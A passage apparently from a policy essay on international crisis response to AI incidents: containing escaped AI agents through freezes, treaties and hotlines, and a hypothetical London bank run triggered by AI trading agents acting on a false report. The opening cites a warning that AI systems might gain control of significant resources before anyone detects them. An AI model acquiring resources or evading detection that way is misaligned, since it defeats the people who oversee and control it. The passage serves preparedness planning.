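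Even these numbers hold only if the developer notices quickly. RAND warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects them. The draft also doesn't settle what to do if the freeze fails. The next step might be to shut down a whole data centre, which would cut off access to the hospital records stored there. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates quick "circuit-breaker" measures from escalating ones, but says the distinction needs much more work before anyone could use it.

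A treaty would work better than bilateral agreements. Each member would give one agency the power to order a short freeze, keep that agency open at night, and use the power when another member asked. A freeze could serve as the minimum response that Just Security leaves undefined. Since a treaty may take years, governments could start with the cloud firms, which can already suspend dangerous customers under their contracts. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime also has a round-the-clock network of contacts, though only for its members and for police work.

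A shared technical body could help the firms recognise the agents, but it couldn't order anyone to switch off a server. The planned hotline between Washington and Beijing would matter if some copies were in China, but as well as sharing a warning, the two governments would have to agree on the minute when both would act.

### The funding run

Regulators took this danger more seriously in the autumn of 2026. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned on November 16 that AI agents could speed up bank runs. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he was also concerned about traders relying on a few AI models trained on overlapping data. now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) adds that he thought a run could take only minutes, too fast for banks and supervisors to respond in the usual ways. The Bank of England gave a similar warning that month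 about agents that react to the same information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

These warnings are about something that hasn't happened. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) points to technical hurdles and to the fact that ordinary depositors rarely move their money. That is reassuring about household savings, but less so about investment funds, whose managers move money every day.

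In the test case, the run starts in London on a Friday afternoon, when it is 9 a.m. in New York.

| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | AI systems at several funds read the same false report and stop renewing dollar loans |
| 2:10 p.m. | Four British banks cannot replace $30 billion that they must repay that day |
| 2:15 p.m. | The banks begin to sell bonds |
| 2:25 p.m. | The Bank of England calls the New York Fed |
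| 3:00 p.m. | They agree on a swap |
| 3:30 p.m. | The Bank of England lends the dollars to the four banks |

The Bank of England has a standing line, so it can get dollars without the new agreement. But if its contract has the same notice periods as the ECB's, it may have to wait for them. The ECB must request an overnight swap by 8 a.m. New York time, an hour before this run begins. Longer swaps require one business day's notice, and because weekends don't count, the money would arrive on Monday. The two sides can waive both rules, but only if someone with the authority to do so can be reached.

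Dollars that arrive at 3:30 p.m. may still let the banks make their payments that day, but they come too late to prevent the forced sales. If the banks have sold $20 billion of bonds at 5% below their normal price, they have already lost $1 billion, and other investors who saw prices fall may have started selling too.

The central banks could fix part of this by amending their swap contracts to waive the notice periods in advance for certain conditions, or go further and let lending start automatically. The draft agreement's only useful addition would be to let the cybersecurity agencies tell the central banks that the report was false.

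A hotline would add almost nothing because central bankers already have one another's phone numbers, and they don't need a treaty because they already have the power to lend. A shared technical body could be more useful if it started work before the run. Wilkinson and her colleagues suggest extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, to cover shocks that involve AI. The board could begin by listing which funds rely on the same models, since nobody could compile that list in the 90 minutes between the false report and the first loan.
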